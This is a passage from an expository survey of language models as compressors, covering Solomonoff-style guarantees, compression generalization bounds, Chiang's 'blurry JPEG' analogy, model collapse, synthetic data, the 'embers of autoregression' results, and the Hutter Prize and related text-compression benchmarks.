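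Networks might still approximate Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyzed how the guarantee changes if a network's expected total loss is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the additional prediction error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment with weight *w*, however, it can be as large as η/*w*, up to a constant factor. For an environment with a 20-bit description, that is about a million times η.

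The proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a particular opening, where it guesses at random for a long stretch. That opening hardly ever occurs in the training mixture, so the guesses barely affect the average loss. In an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor fails every time. Real networks don't necessarily fail this way, but a nearly perfect average loss can't by itself rule out very bad predictions in unusual situations.

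### Guarantees from compressed models

Learning theorists have also used compressibility to prove that particular language models generalize, meaning that they predict new text and not only their training text. The reasoning is that there are few short programs, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large sample by luck. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the expected loss on new data is at most

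training loss + Δ √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

where *m* is the number of independent training samples, Δ is the range of possible losses, and *P* is the model's weight under a prior chosen in advance. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used Solomonoff's prior. Although *K* is uncomputable, the size of any compressed version of a model is an upper limit on it, up to a small overhead, so they could calculate a valid guarantee from a file size.

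They applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, and counted each document as one sample. To make the model compressible enough, they trained only a small set of numbers, from which the program computes changes to the full set of weights.

| Model | Guaranteed maximum loss (bits per token) | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 small | 12.12 | 10.53 |
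| Ordinary GPT-2 small | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model had a meaningful guarantee, since 12.12 is better than guessing, but it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicted far better, but its guarantee was worthless. Compressibility of this kind is therefore enough to prove that a model generalizes to some extent, but a model can generalize well without it.

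*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses tokens instead of documents as the samples. This gives far more samples, so the formula works for much larger models. The paper applies it to versions of Llama 2 that store most weights in about two bits each, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The guarantees are 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-weight model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-weight one, while random guessing would give 14.97. The larger model has the lower training loss but the worse guarantee, because it takes up ten times as many bits, which roughly triples the penalty.

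With the changed sample, the guarantee applies only to contexts already in the dataset. It limits the average loss if a fresh next token were drawn for each of them. This covers more than recall, since many sentences could have continued differently. Neither version guarantees that a model's output is true, or that the model can handle problems unlike those in the data.

### Information for an observer with limited computation

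Kolmogorov complexity, like entropy, ignores how long a calculation takes. Finzi and colleagues propose adding a time limit to the two-part code. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected length of the data encoded with it. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can learn. The expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to that observer.

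Under this definition, the output of the generator that stretches a 1,000-bit seed to 2,000 bits has nearly 2,000 bits of apparent randomness, nearly twice its Shannon entropy, and almost no learnable structure.

The researchers also tested the idea by training language-model networks on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change in steps according to the colours of their neighbours. Eight bits specify any of the 256 possible rules, so all of them are about equally simple to an observer with unlimited computation. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss soon stopped falling because there was little left to learn. With rule 30, the networks made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two.

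A second experiment with rule 54 is relevant to Sutskever's claim that good compression requires capturing the process behind the data. Networks that predicted the final row directly became more complex as they were given more compute, probably because they were learning how moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the description length dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself. When compute is limited, the best compressor of some data may therefore be a large collection of approximate regularities, even if a very simple process produced the data.

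Epiplexity is hard to measure because nobody can search all programs. Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead, and estimate a network's description length either from the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, or with a more rigorous method that typically takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute to produce and that a network could train on directly.

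Epiplexity separates how much a model has learned from how well it predicts. In one test, some networks were trained on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games with the final position written first. Shannon's entropy is the same for both orders, but the second is harder because predicting the moves requires inferring how the game could have reached that position. Training on it resulted in a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the position-first networks solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

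## The blurry JPEG analogy

Solomonoff, Hutter and Sutskever treated good compression as a route to intelligence. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) instead used compression to argue that ChatGPT understands less than it seems to. The *New Yorker* published the essay on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called it "a brilliant analogy" the same day. The essay makes several claims, some of which could be true without the others.

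### From a photocopier to ChatGPT

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but in the copy all three were 14.13. The copier used a lossy image format, JBIG2, which saves space by finding patches of a page that look alike and storing only one of them. In this case it stored one label and reused it for all three rooms. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, without the blur that would have warned the workers of an error.

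Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose internet access forever and wants to keep the text of the web on a server with 1% of the necessary space. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that far, so this person writes a program that stores statistical regularities instead of the words. Nobody can look up an exact quotation on the server, so the person adds an interface that answers questions with the gist of the text. Chiang thinks this sounds a lot like ChatGPT, which he describes as a blurry JPEG of the web. The blur is hard to see because the output is always grammatical.

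The 1% figure in the analogy is hypothetical, but it is close to the ratio for some real models. Llama 3.1 405B's weights take up about 1.4% as much space as its training text.

Chiang concluded that a blurry copy is of little use to people who still have the original. He doubted that a language model could replace a search engine, and he thought writers shouldn't start from its drafts.

### What the essay claims

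Chiang writes that someone looking for an exact sequence of words in ChatGPT will never find it. Researchers can test this by giving a model the opening of a document and comparing its continuation with the original. One long exact match would refute the claim as he states it. A weaker claim, that most of the web can't be recovered word for word, could still be true after many such matches, and Llama's storage figures already support it.

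Chiang also calls hallucinations "compression artifacts". If an algorithm discards 99% of a text, he reasons, much of what it rebuilds will be made up. Image programs fill in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, and Chiang sees the same interpolation when ChatGPT describes losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. His claim implies several tests, though the essay doesn't spell them out. Errors should be most common for facts that rarely appear in the training text, because storing those reduces the loss least. A larger model trained on the same text should make fewer errors. A discarded fact should also stay lost however the question is phrased. If a model gives the wrong date but reliably gives the right one when the user rewords the question, the date was in the weights and something other than compression caused the error.

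Chiang argues that ChatGPT seems to understand its material because it paraphrases. A lossless version would answer every question with a quotation, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Because ChatGPT rewords its material, it resembles a student who has grasped the lesson. This is partly a claim about readers, which an experimenter could test by asking them how much understanding they see in quoted and reworded answers. The result wouldn't show whether the model understands anything, since a system that did would also use its own words. Testing for understanding requires problems whose answers nobody has written down.

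Chiang turned to arithmetic for such problems, and here he partly agrees with Hutter. As with square roots, the best way to compress a million worked sums is probably to store a procedure, in this case a calculator program. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits it was right only 10% of the time, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Most of its correct answers weren't on the web, so it hadn't just memorized them. Chiang concluded that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic. This is the essay's most useful test because a model could pass or fail it. By the same reasoning, a later model that could add numbers of any length without an external calculator would have learned arithmetic itself.

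### Frozen concentrate and simulators

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied a week later, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), that JPEG is the wrong kind of compression. A JPEG program is meant to reproduce one particular picture, but ChatGPT doesn't need to reproduce a particular Wikipedia article, because many other articles would explain the subject as well or better. Fortnow compares training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text adds fresh randomness.

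The formal version is a two-part description. For a text *x*, find the shortest program *p* that describes a set of *m* texts, including *x*, such that

|*p*| + log₂ *m* ≈ *K*(*x*)

where |*p*| is the program's length in bits. The program contains everything systematic about *x*, and the other log₂ *m* bits only pick *x* out of the set. For the 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads, a concentrate keeps the 10 bits that give the number of heads, throws away the 876 or so that identify the exact sequence, and on request picks another sequence with 700 heads at random.

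On this view, much of what a model loses is harmless because the exact wording of an article is largely arbitrary, but a date of birth is not. If *p* is too short to include the date, the set will contain articles with many different dates, and a random choice will probably give a false one. Fortnow accepts that real systems will make mistakes, since no algorithm can find the ideal *p* and a usable one must also run quickly. A hallucination can come from missing information under both analogies, but the model has restored a detail badly in the JPEG analogy and treated it as random in Fortnow's.

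A reader who commented on the post defended Chiang, arguing that ChatGPT does recreate its original if the original is the knowledge and grammar in the training data and the required accuracy is low enough. This defense makes the analogy nearly empty, because without a fixed measure of error, almost any system trained on text would count as recreating its original.

Another reply compares a language model to a simulator instead of a compressor. The model can play many characters, and the prompt determines which one appears. In ChatGPT, further training has made the assistant the default character. A model that fails a word problem as the assistant may solve it when the user asks it to answer as an algebra teacher, whereas a JPEG shows every viewer the same picture. People who favour this comparison add that "it only predicts text" describes how a model was trained but explains little about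 what it does, just as knowing that evolution favours spreading genes explains little about what a person says in conversation.

The simulator analogy explains the influence of prompts better than the JPEG analogy does, but it doesn't predict which facts a model will get wrong. A model simulating a historian still can't recall a date that is in neither its weights nor the prompt. A model could therefore be a simulator that relies on a lossy store of facts.

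### The forecast about GPT-4

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Chiang predicted that the company would have made every effort to exclude text generated by ChatGPT or any other language model from the new model's training data. In his analogy, training on such text is like resaving a JPEG, which adds artifacts each time. He wrote that excluding it would unintentionally confirm that the analogy was useful. He also wrote that the analogy would "no longer be applicable" if models started to produce output as good as their input, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

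OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published the following month, states that the company used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, in training GPT-4 to reduce hallucination, the fault that Chiang blamed on compression. The forecast was therefore wrong for training as a whole.

The report provides little evidence about pretraining, which uses most of the training text. The vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's launch, so there was almost no ChatGPT text to exclude. OpenAI didn't disclose how it built the dataset, so it's unclear whether it removed text by older models. Even a deliberate exclusion would have been weak evidence for the analogy, since a developer might also avoid such text because it repeats what the dataset already contains.

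### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment like photocopying a photocopy. They further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then fed it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, used it to generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained a new model on the output. They repeated this for nine generations.

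The model trained on real articles had an average perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain village, and a perfect model of those sentences writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model will learn from text that never mentions the village, and no later generation could bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output, a model that chooses from a fixed list of items will eventually produce only one of them.

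The experiment probably overstates how quickly this happens. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual text even if the model is perfect. The damage also depended on discarding the original articles. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers mixed a random 10% of them into each generation's training data.

On the real web, new pages mostly join the old ones instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training small models from scratch on a collection of children's stories and having each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old, the loss rose with each generation. When the researchers added them to all the earlier stories, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had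 written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from language models.)

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where each model fits a linear formula to noisy data generated by the one before. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Training data for the *n*th model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
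| Newest generated data only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, but *n* times as much | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | at most 1.55 | at most 1.64 |

In the last case, the error never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many generations follow, even though the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with the original data kept, and details such as glasses seemed to vanish.

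*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the regression result, because the proof calls that lack of improvement "collapse", whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for errors that keep rising from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them in conflict, and argues that people have turned it into an oversimplified threat. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes only from stable sources.

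### A blurrier web

Chiang also predicted that the web would become "a blurrier version of itself" as people published more machine-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected.

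*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for this blurring in 33 monthly samples of newly published English-language websites, ending in May 2025. AI-written and AI-assisted sites were more alike in meaning than other sites, with an average similarity score 33% higher, and months with more AI text had less variety overall. But the study found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either the rate of false statements or how far gzip could shrink the pages. This is evidence that the web has lost variety, but not that it has become less accurate. With so few monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest rise in errors.

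### How developers use synthetic text

Developers now filter out some of the machine-written text they find and add text that they generate on purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese open model, describes removing mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, much as Chiang expected. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the training data included synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and that OpenAI used specialized models to produce examples for tasks and languages with little existing data. Anthropic also lists synthetic data in a disclosure required by California law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). These documents don't give the proportion of synthetic text or separate pretraining from post-training.

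Much of the synthetic text used for pretraining is rephrased from existing text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a method in which a small model rewrites real web pages in a more useful form, such as questions and answers. This is closer to editing than to photocopying a photocopy, because the facts can come from the page the model is given rather than from its weights.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary web text, rephrased text and model-written textbooks by training more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself gave no speed-up. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from outlines, with no source text to follow, gave a notably higher loss. This is roughly what we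 would expect from the JPEG analogy, although the textbooks also differed in style from the text used to measure loss. The study covered only one generation of synthetic data.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports an experiment in training a language model without ordinary web text. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities used language models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. A model with 600 million weights trained on this material scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on English Wikipedia or educational documents, even after the researchers trained those models further on answering questions. It lagged well behind a similar-sized open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on tests of broad web knowledge, which a few tens of thousands of articles can't supply.

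Chiang suggested judging a model by whether a company would train its successor on the model's output. Companies now do this, but it doesn't meet his condition for abandoning the analogy, which was that the output be as good as the input. OpenAI kept crawling the web until about May 2026 and worked with experienced professionals to create new training data, so it evidently still needs text that its models can't produce. The condition is also a doubtful test of lossiness, because text from a lossy copy can be better training material than the original. For example, a textbook leaves out most of what is in the research papers behind it, yet students learn faster from the textbook. The success of synthetic data therefore doesn't refute the analogy.

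## The objection that compression restates the objective

Chiang and Sutskever drew opposite conclusions about understanding from the idea that a language model is a compressor, so the idea itself may not have much content. The argument that it has almost none is short:

1. Pretraining reduces a model's loss, and so the length of the code that the model would give the text.
2. Every model trained this way is therefore a compressor, however crude or capable it is.
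3. A description that fits all of them can't explain how they differ.

A program can count how often each word in a novel follows each other word and use the proportions as its probabilities. No other model that looks only at the previous word gives that novel a shorter code, so the program meets the pretraining objective as well as any model of its kind can. But it writes text like the sample that Shannon assembled by turning the pages of a book, and it can't answer questions. Calling both this program and GPT-4 compressors doesn't explain why only GPT-4 can.

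The amount of compression is the loss in other units. To say that GPT-4 is more capable because it compresses much better is therefore to say that models with a lower loss are more capable, which itself needs explaining. The loss also doesn't fully determine what a model can do. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes models that had the same pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and models tended to keep improving on those tasks if training continued after the loss had levelled off.

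Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes a similar complaint about the phrase "just next-token predictors", which is accurate but misleading as a complete account. A language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44, even though all of them were predicting tokens. Lin also lists "a blurry JPEG" among the phrases that mislead when people take them out of context, though Lin describes the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training data.

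Psychologists who study reading have a similar dispute. Surprisal theory holds that words take more effort to read when they are less predictable in context, and researchers now usually calculate this unpredictability, or surprisal, with a language model. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a number any language model can produce explains little until someone specifies what the reader represents and computes. They compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, another small model, on words that people had chosen to complete sentences. The two models' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92, but GPT-2's changed sharply at its last layer, while Pythia's grew gradually from layer to layer.

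In 2025, the maintainers of a set of reading times cited by more than 120 papers found that the original release had matched the times to the wrong words, one position off. Published studies had already reported that surprisal predicted the misaligned times.

### Explaining a system by its task

The third step of the objection is correct, but it only rules out explaining differences between trained predictors. A description that fits all of them could still explain something they have in common.

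*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations of this kind with a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. If we know that it adds, we can explain why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. This explanation is informative even though it applies equally to every cash register, mechanical or electronic.

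The objective is a natural place to start with a language model because people wrote it down, whereas nobody designed the procedures inside the network. But a network trained to predict may have found only a rough substitute for the ideal solution, unlike a cash register, which does the addition it was built to do. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) therefore argues that Marr's levels suit the learning process but apply only trivially to the trained network unless researchers can interpret its internal states. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept computational-level accounts, provided they reveal properties of the system that hold whatever algorithm it uses.

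One such property may be what a model keeps track of. To predict the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, you need the number of heads and tails so far but can forget their order. These counts are a predictive sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that is enough for prediction. Zhang, Li and colleagues show in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the internal states of next-token predictors correspond to such summaries.

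### Embers of autoregression

A less obvious prediction is that a model should do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derived this from the training objective and tested it on five models. An earlier version, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), gave the effect its name; autoregression is another term for next-token prediction. The researchers compare the effect to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a spine that evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

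The derivation uses Bayes' rule. A model looking for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the input fits a proposed output, and the second is how probable that output is as text, regardless of the input. In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained model's estimates are imperfect, so it gives some wrong answers a little probability. It can then rank a wrong answer above the right one if the wrong answer is much more common as text.

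For example, McCoy and colleagues enciphered the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose the model's reading of the cipher favoured "chanted" by 90 to 1, but "changed" was 1,000 times as probable in that sentence. The combined odds would be about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. That reading would provide 6.5 bits of evidence for "chanted", but the surprisal of "changed" would be 10 bits lower.

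The 11 tasks included ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and recalling birthdays. Most have a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. For the probable sentences, the researchers used text from a news service. For the improbable ones, they replaced some words with unlikely alternatives and then shuffled the order. GPT-4's results included:

| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
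|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is scrambled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is scrambled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is scrambled words | 2% |
| Count the letters in a list | Answer is 30 | 97% | Answer is 29 | 17% |
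| Encode text by shifting letters by 13 | Input is an ordinary sentence | 21% | Input is scrambled words | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |

The last row reflects a second prediction, that models should do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, because they have seen fewer examples. Web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Given a message with a shift of 10, it once produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The derivation implies this result for a model that can't read the cipher at all, since it can rely only on the probability of the output. All five models were also better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse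 alphabetical order.

The third prediction was that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output, except where a model can't work out the answer and needs to have seen it in training. As predicted, input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where it had a large effect on all five models.

These predictions could have failed, and a few results went against them or were inconclusive. The probability of the answer made no significant difference when Claude 3 formed acronyms. Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare ciphers well, which suggests it had learned a more general procedure. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher in every condition, so its results couldn't show an effect.

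McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others. When they told GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy on ciphers rose substantially, but some cases were still harder than others. They also expected a model that could write and run a program to do well, because a program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the message is likely.

### Reasoning models and later tests

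The models in that experiment date from 2023 and early 2024. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the researchers tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

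The effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from words' first letters and 99.9% when it used their second letters, although the second task took far more tokens. To check whether the tests had become too easy, the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". The gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order then reappeared.

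McCoy and colleagues consider both findings consistent with their approach. Training on reasoning would explain the improvement, and training on text would explain the remaining gap. This is plausible, but an explanation that fits either result is harder to refute than the original predictions were. Testing it would require specifying in advance how much a given amount of reasoning training should shrink the gap.

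Later studies of related effects have mixed results. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), in the condition where GPT-4o did best, it exactly decoded 36% of natural text and 20% of random text with a shift of 12. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested questions about complicated sentences describing plausible or implausible events. On hard questions at the sixth level of complexity, Claude's accuracy without reasoning was 18.0% for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. With reasoning, it was 58.8% and 60.8%, so the small advantage for plausible sentences disappeared. But reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Plausibility isn't the same as the probability of the answer, so the second study tests the original prediction only indirectly.

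*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested two open models that take images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma4-31B. When the models had to count things in pictures that contradicted common knowledge, they often gave the right answer a probability near zero, so the bias persists in some recent models. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt greatly raised that probability and hardly changed the results for real pictures. Since a prompt doesn't change the weights, training had not discarded the ability to count correctly in these cases.

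### What the prediction owes to compression

The embers experiments answer part of the objection, because they show that the objective can lead to predictions that people hadn't thought to test. They give less support to compression as an explanation. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer's probability would probably affect any system that models the distribution of text, and that the task's frequency would probably affect any system that learns from statistics. The derivation also doesn't require the model to store a reduced copy of anything.

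The derivation also needs more than the objective. In web text, a cipher is followed by its correctly decoded message, so a perfect predictor would give the wrong answers no probability, however common they were as text. The effect appears only if the model predicts imperfectly, and the objective doesn't specify how or why it will. Possible causes include too few examples, a network that can't carry out the procedure in the steps available, and too little room in the weights.

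Compression could add two things that don't follow from the objective of reducing the loss. A limit on storage forces a model to give up some information, and a preference for short descriptions favours a procedure over a table with the same loss. Some models have equal losses but different abilities, so something besides the objective affects the outcome, but this doesn't show that either the limit or the preference is responsible.

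### A standard for compression explanations

An explanation in terms of compression is useful only if it names a measurable quantity and predicts something we wouldn't already expect from an imperfect text predictor. Some possible result also has to count against it.

Henry Conklin, the lead researcher on "Learning Is Forgetting", concedes part of the objection in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. Conklin writes that compression is "implicit in the very idea of a 'model'", and applies the concept to Morse code, the eyesight of giant clams and memories of high school. Conklin defends its usefulness with measurements. The information bottleneck bound is the most information a model's internal states can carry about what comes next, given how much they keep about the input. Conklin and colleagues report that how close a model comes to this bound predicts its scores on a wide range of benchmarks,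 even across different families of models.

The claim that closeness to the bound predicts scores is about a specific quantity, and it could have turned out false. It would go beyond the training objective if closeness to the bound also predicted differences in ability between models with the same loss. It would add little if closeness predicted scores only because models with a lower loss are also closer to the bound. Conklin also argues that post-training changes which information is worth keeping, which complicates the question for an assistant.

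Chiang's explanation of hallucination can also be stated in terms of a quantity, the storage that facts take up. But its most obvious prediction, that errors will be most common for rare facts, doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives. A system that learns from statistics would have trouble with rarely seen facts even if it had unlimited storage, so the birthday results fit either account. A more specific prediction is that facts compete for space. If developers add many other facts to the training data, a model that is already full should get worse at recalling a given fact, even if that fact appears as many times as before. If recall depended only on how often the fact appeared, the storage explanation would be wrong.

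## Compression contests and measurements

Explaining language models as compressors requires a way to measure compression, and the simplest is the size of the compressed file. Contests have ranked programs by this size since 2006, and researchers have more recently tested large language models in a similar way. The rankings depend heavily on whether the measured size includes the model itself.

### The Hutter Prize

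Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006. Contestants try to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, into the smallest file from which a program can restore every byte. About three quarters of enwik9 is ordinary text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting code. Until 2020 the contest used only the first 100 million bytes, a file called enwik8.

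Hutter's premise is that understanding a text helps compress it. The FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* illustrates this with a passage about HTML and XML documents with twelve words missing. Someone who only matched patterns could fill in "HTML" and "XML" near the end, because those words precede "documents" earlier in the passage. Someone who can count could fill in "two", because the sentence goes on to list two types of reference. Guessing "SGML" takes knowledge of markup languages. A program that makes such guesses well needs fewer bits to encode those words.

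The score is a description length, the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. If program size didn't count, a contestant could submit an empty compressed file and a one-gigabyte program that contains enwik9 and prints it. A huge language model trained on Wikipedia could do the same thing less obviously. Machine learning researchers usually guard against memorization by testing on held-out text, but according to the FAQ, text from the web may already be in the training data. Because program size counts, contestants gain nothing by moving text from the compressed file into the program.

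The FAQ also defends requiring exact reconstruction, on the grounds that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a list of corrections. That is true, but if a program stored the gist of an article and rebuilt it in other words, the corrections might take up nearly as much space as the article.

Programs must run on a single processor core with at most 10 gigabytes of memory, and finish in about 50 hours on the test machine. The rules exclude GPUs, the chips on which developers train neural networks, because Hutter wants to reward ideas rather than spending. A new entry has to beat the record by at least 1%, and it earns

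€500,000 × (*L* − *S*) / *L*

where *L* is the old record and *S* the new total size. The €500,000 in the formula stays the same after each award.

As of April 2026, the record on the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, which improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950. The record has fallen by 5% since 2019, close to the 1% a year that Hutter considered the realistic maximum.

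### A network that learns while it compresses

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney runs a second ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, using the same file. It also counts the size of the decompressor, but Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* set no limit on time or memory. Contestants can therefore use neural networks that would be too slow for the prize.

| Program | Method | Total size (megabytes) | Bits per byte | Time to compress |
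|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Pointers to repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 | Under 2 minutes |
| fx2-cmix | Many small predictors combined | 110.4 | 0.88 | About 3 days |
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 | About 3 days |
| tufazip | Transformer | 105.4 | 0.84 | About a week |

*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes how a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, which put it in second place on 7 September 2026. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November a dozen programs could beat that score, but all of them combined a neural network with other methods.

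Tufazip is a prequential code, like the one Alice and Bob used. The compressor and the decoder start with identical networks, and each trains its own copy on every stretch of enwik9 before moving on to the next.

The network has 163 million weights. At 16 bits each they would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole submission, but the submission can leave them out because the decoder learns them again. It does include a model of 34 million weights as a head start, trained in advance and compressed to about one bit per weight. This model takes up 4.33 megabytes, so it is worth including only if it saves at least 0.035 bits per byte of enwik9.

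Even a slight difference in rounding between the two computations could make the decoder decode everything after it incorrectly. Bellard (2021), in *NNCP v2*, had already set a record on enwik9 with a Transformer, using a single GPU for a few days. Tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs and takes about a week to compress and another week to decompress. The prize's rules exclude it for this reason, although on size alone it would have earned roughly €24,000. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models "conveniently left out runtime considerations".

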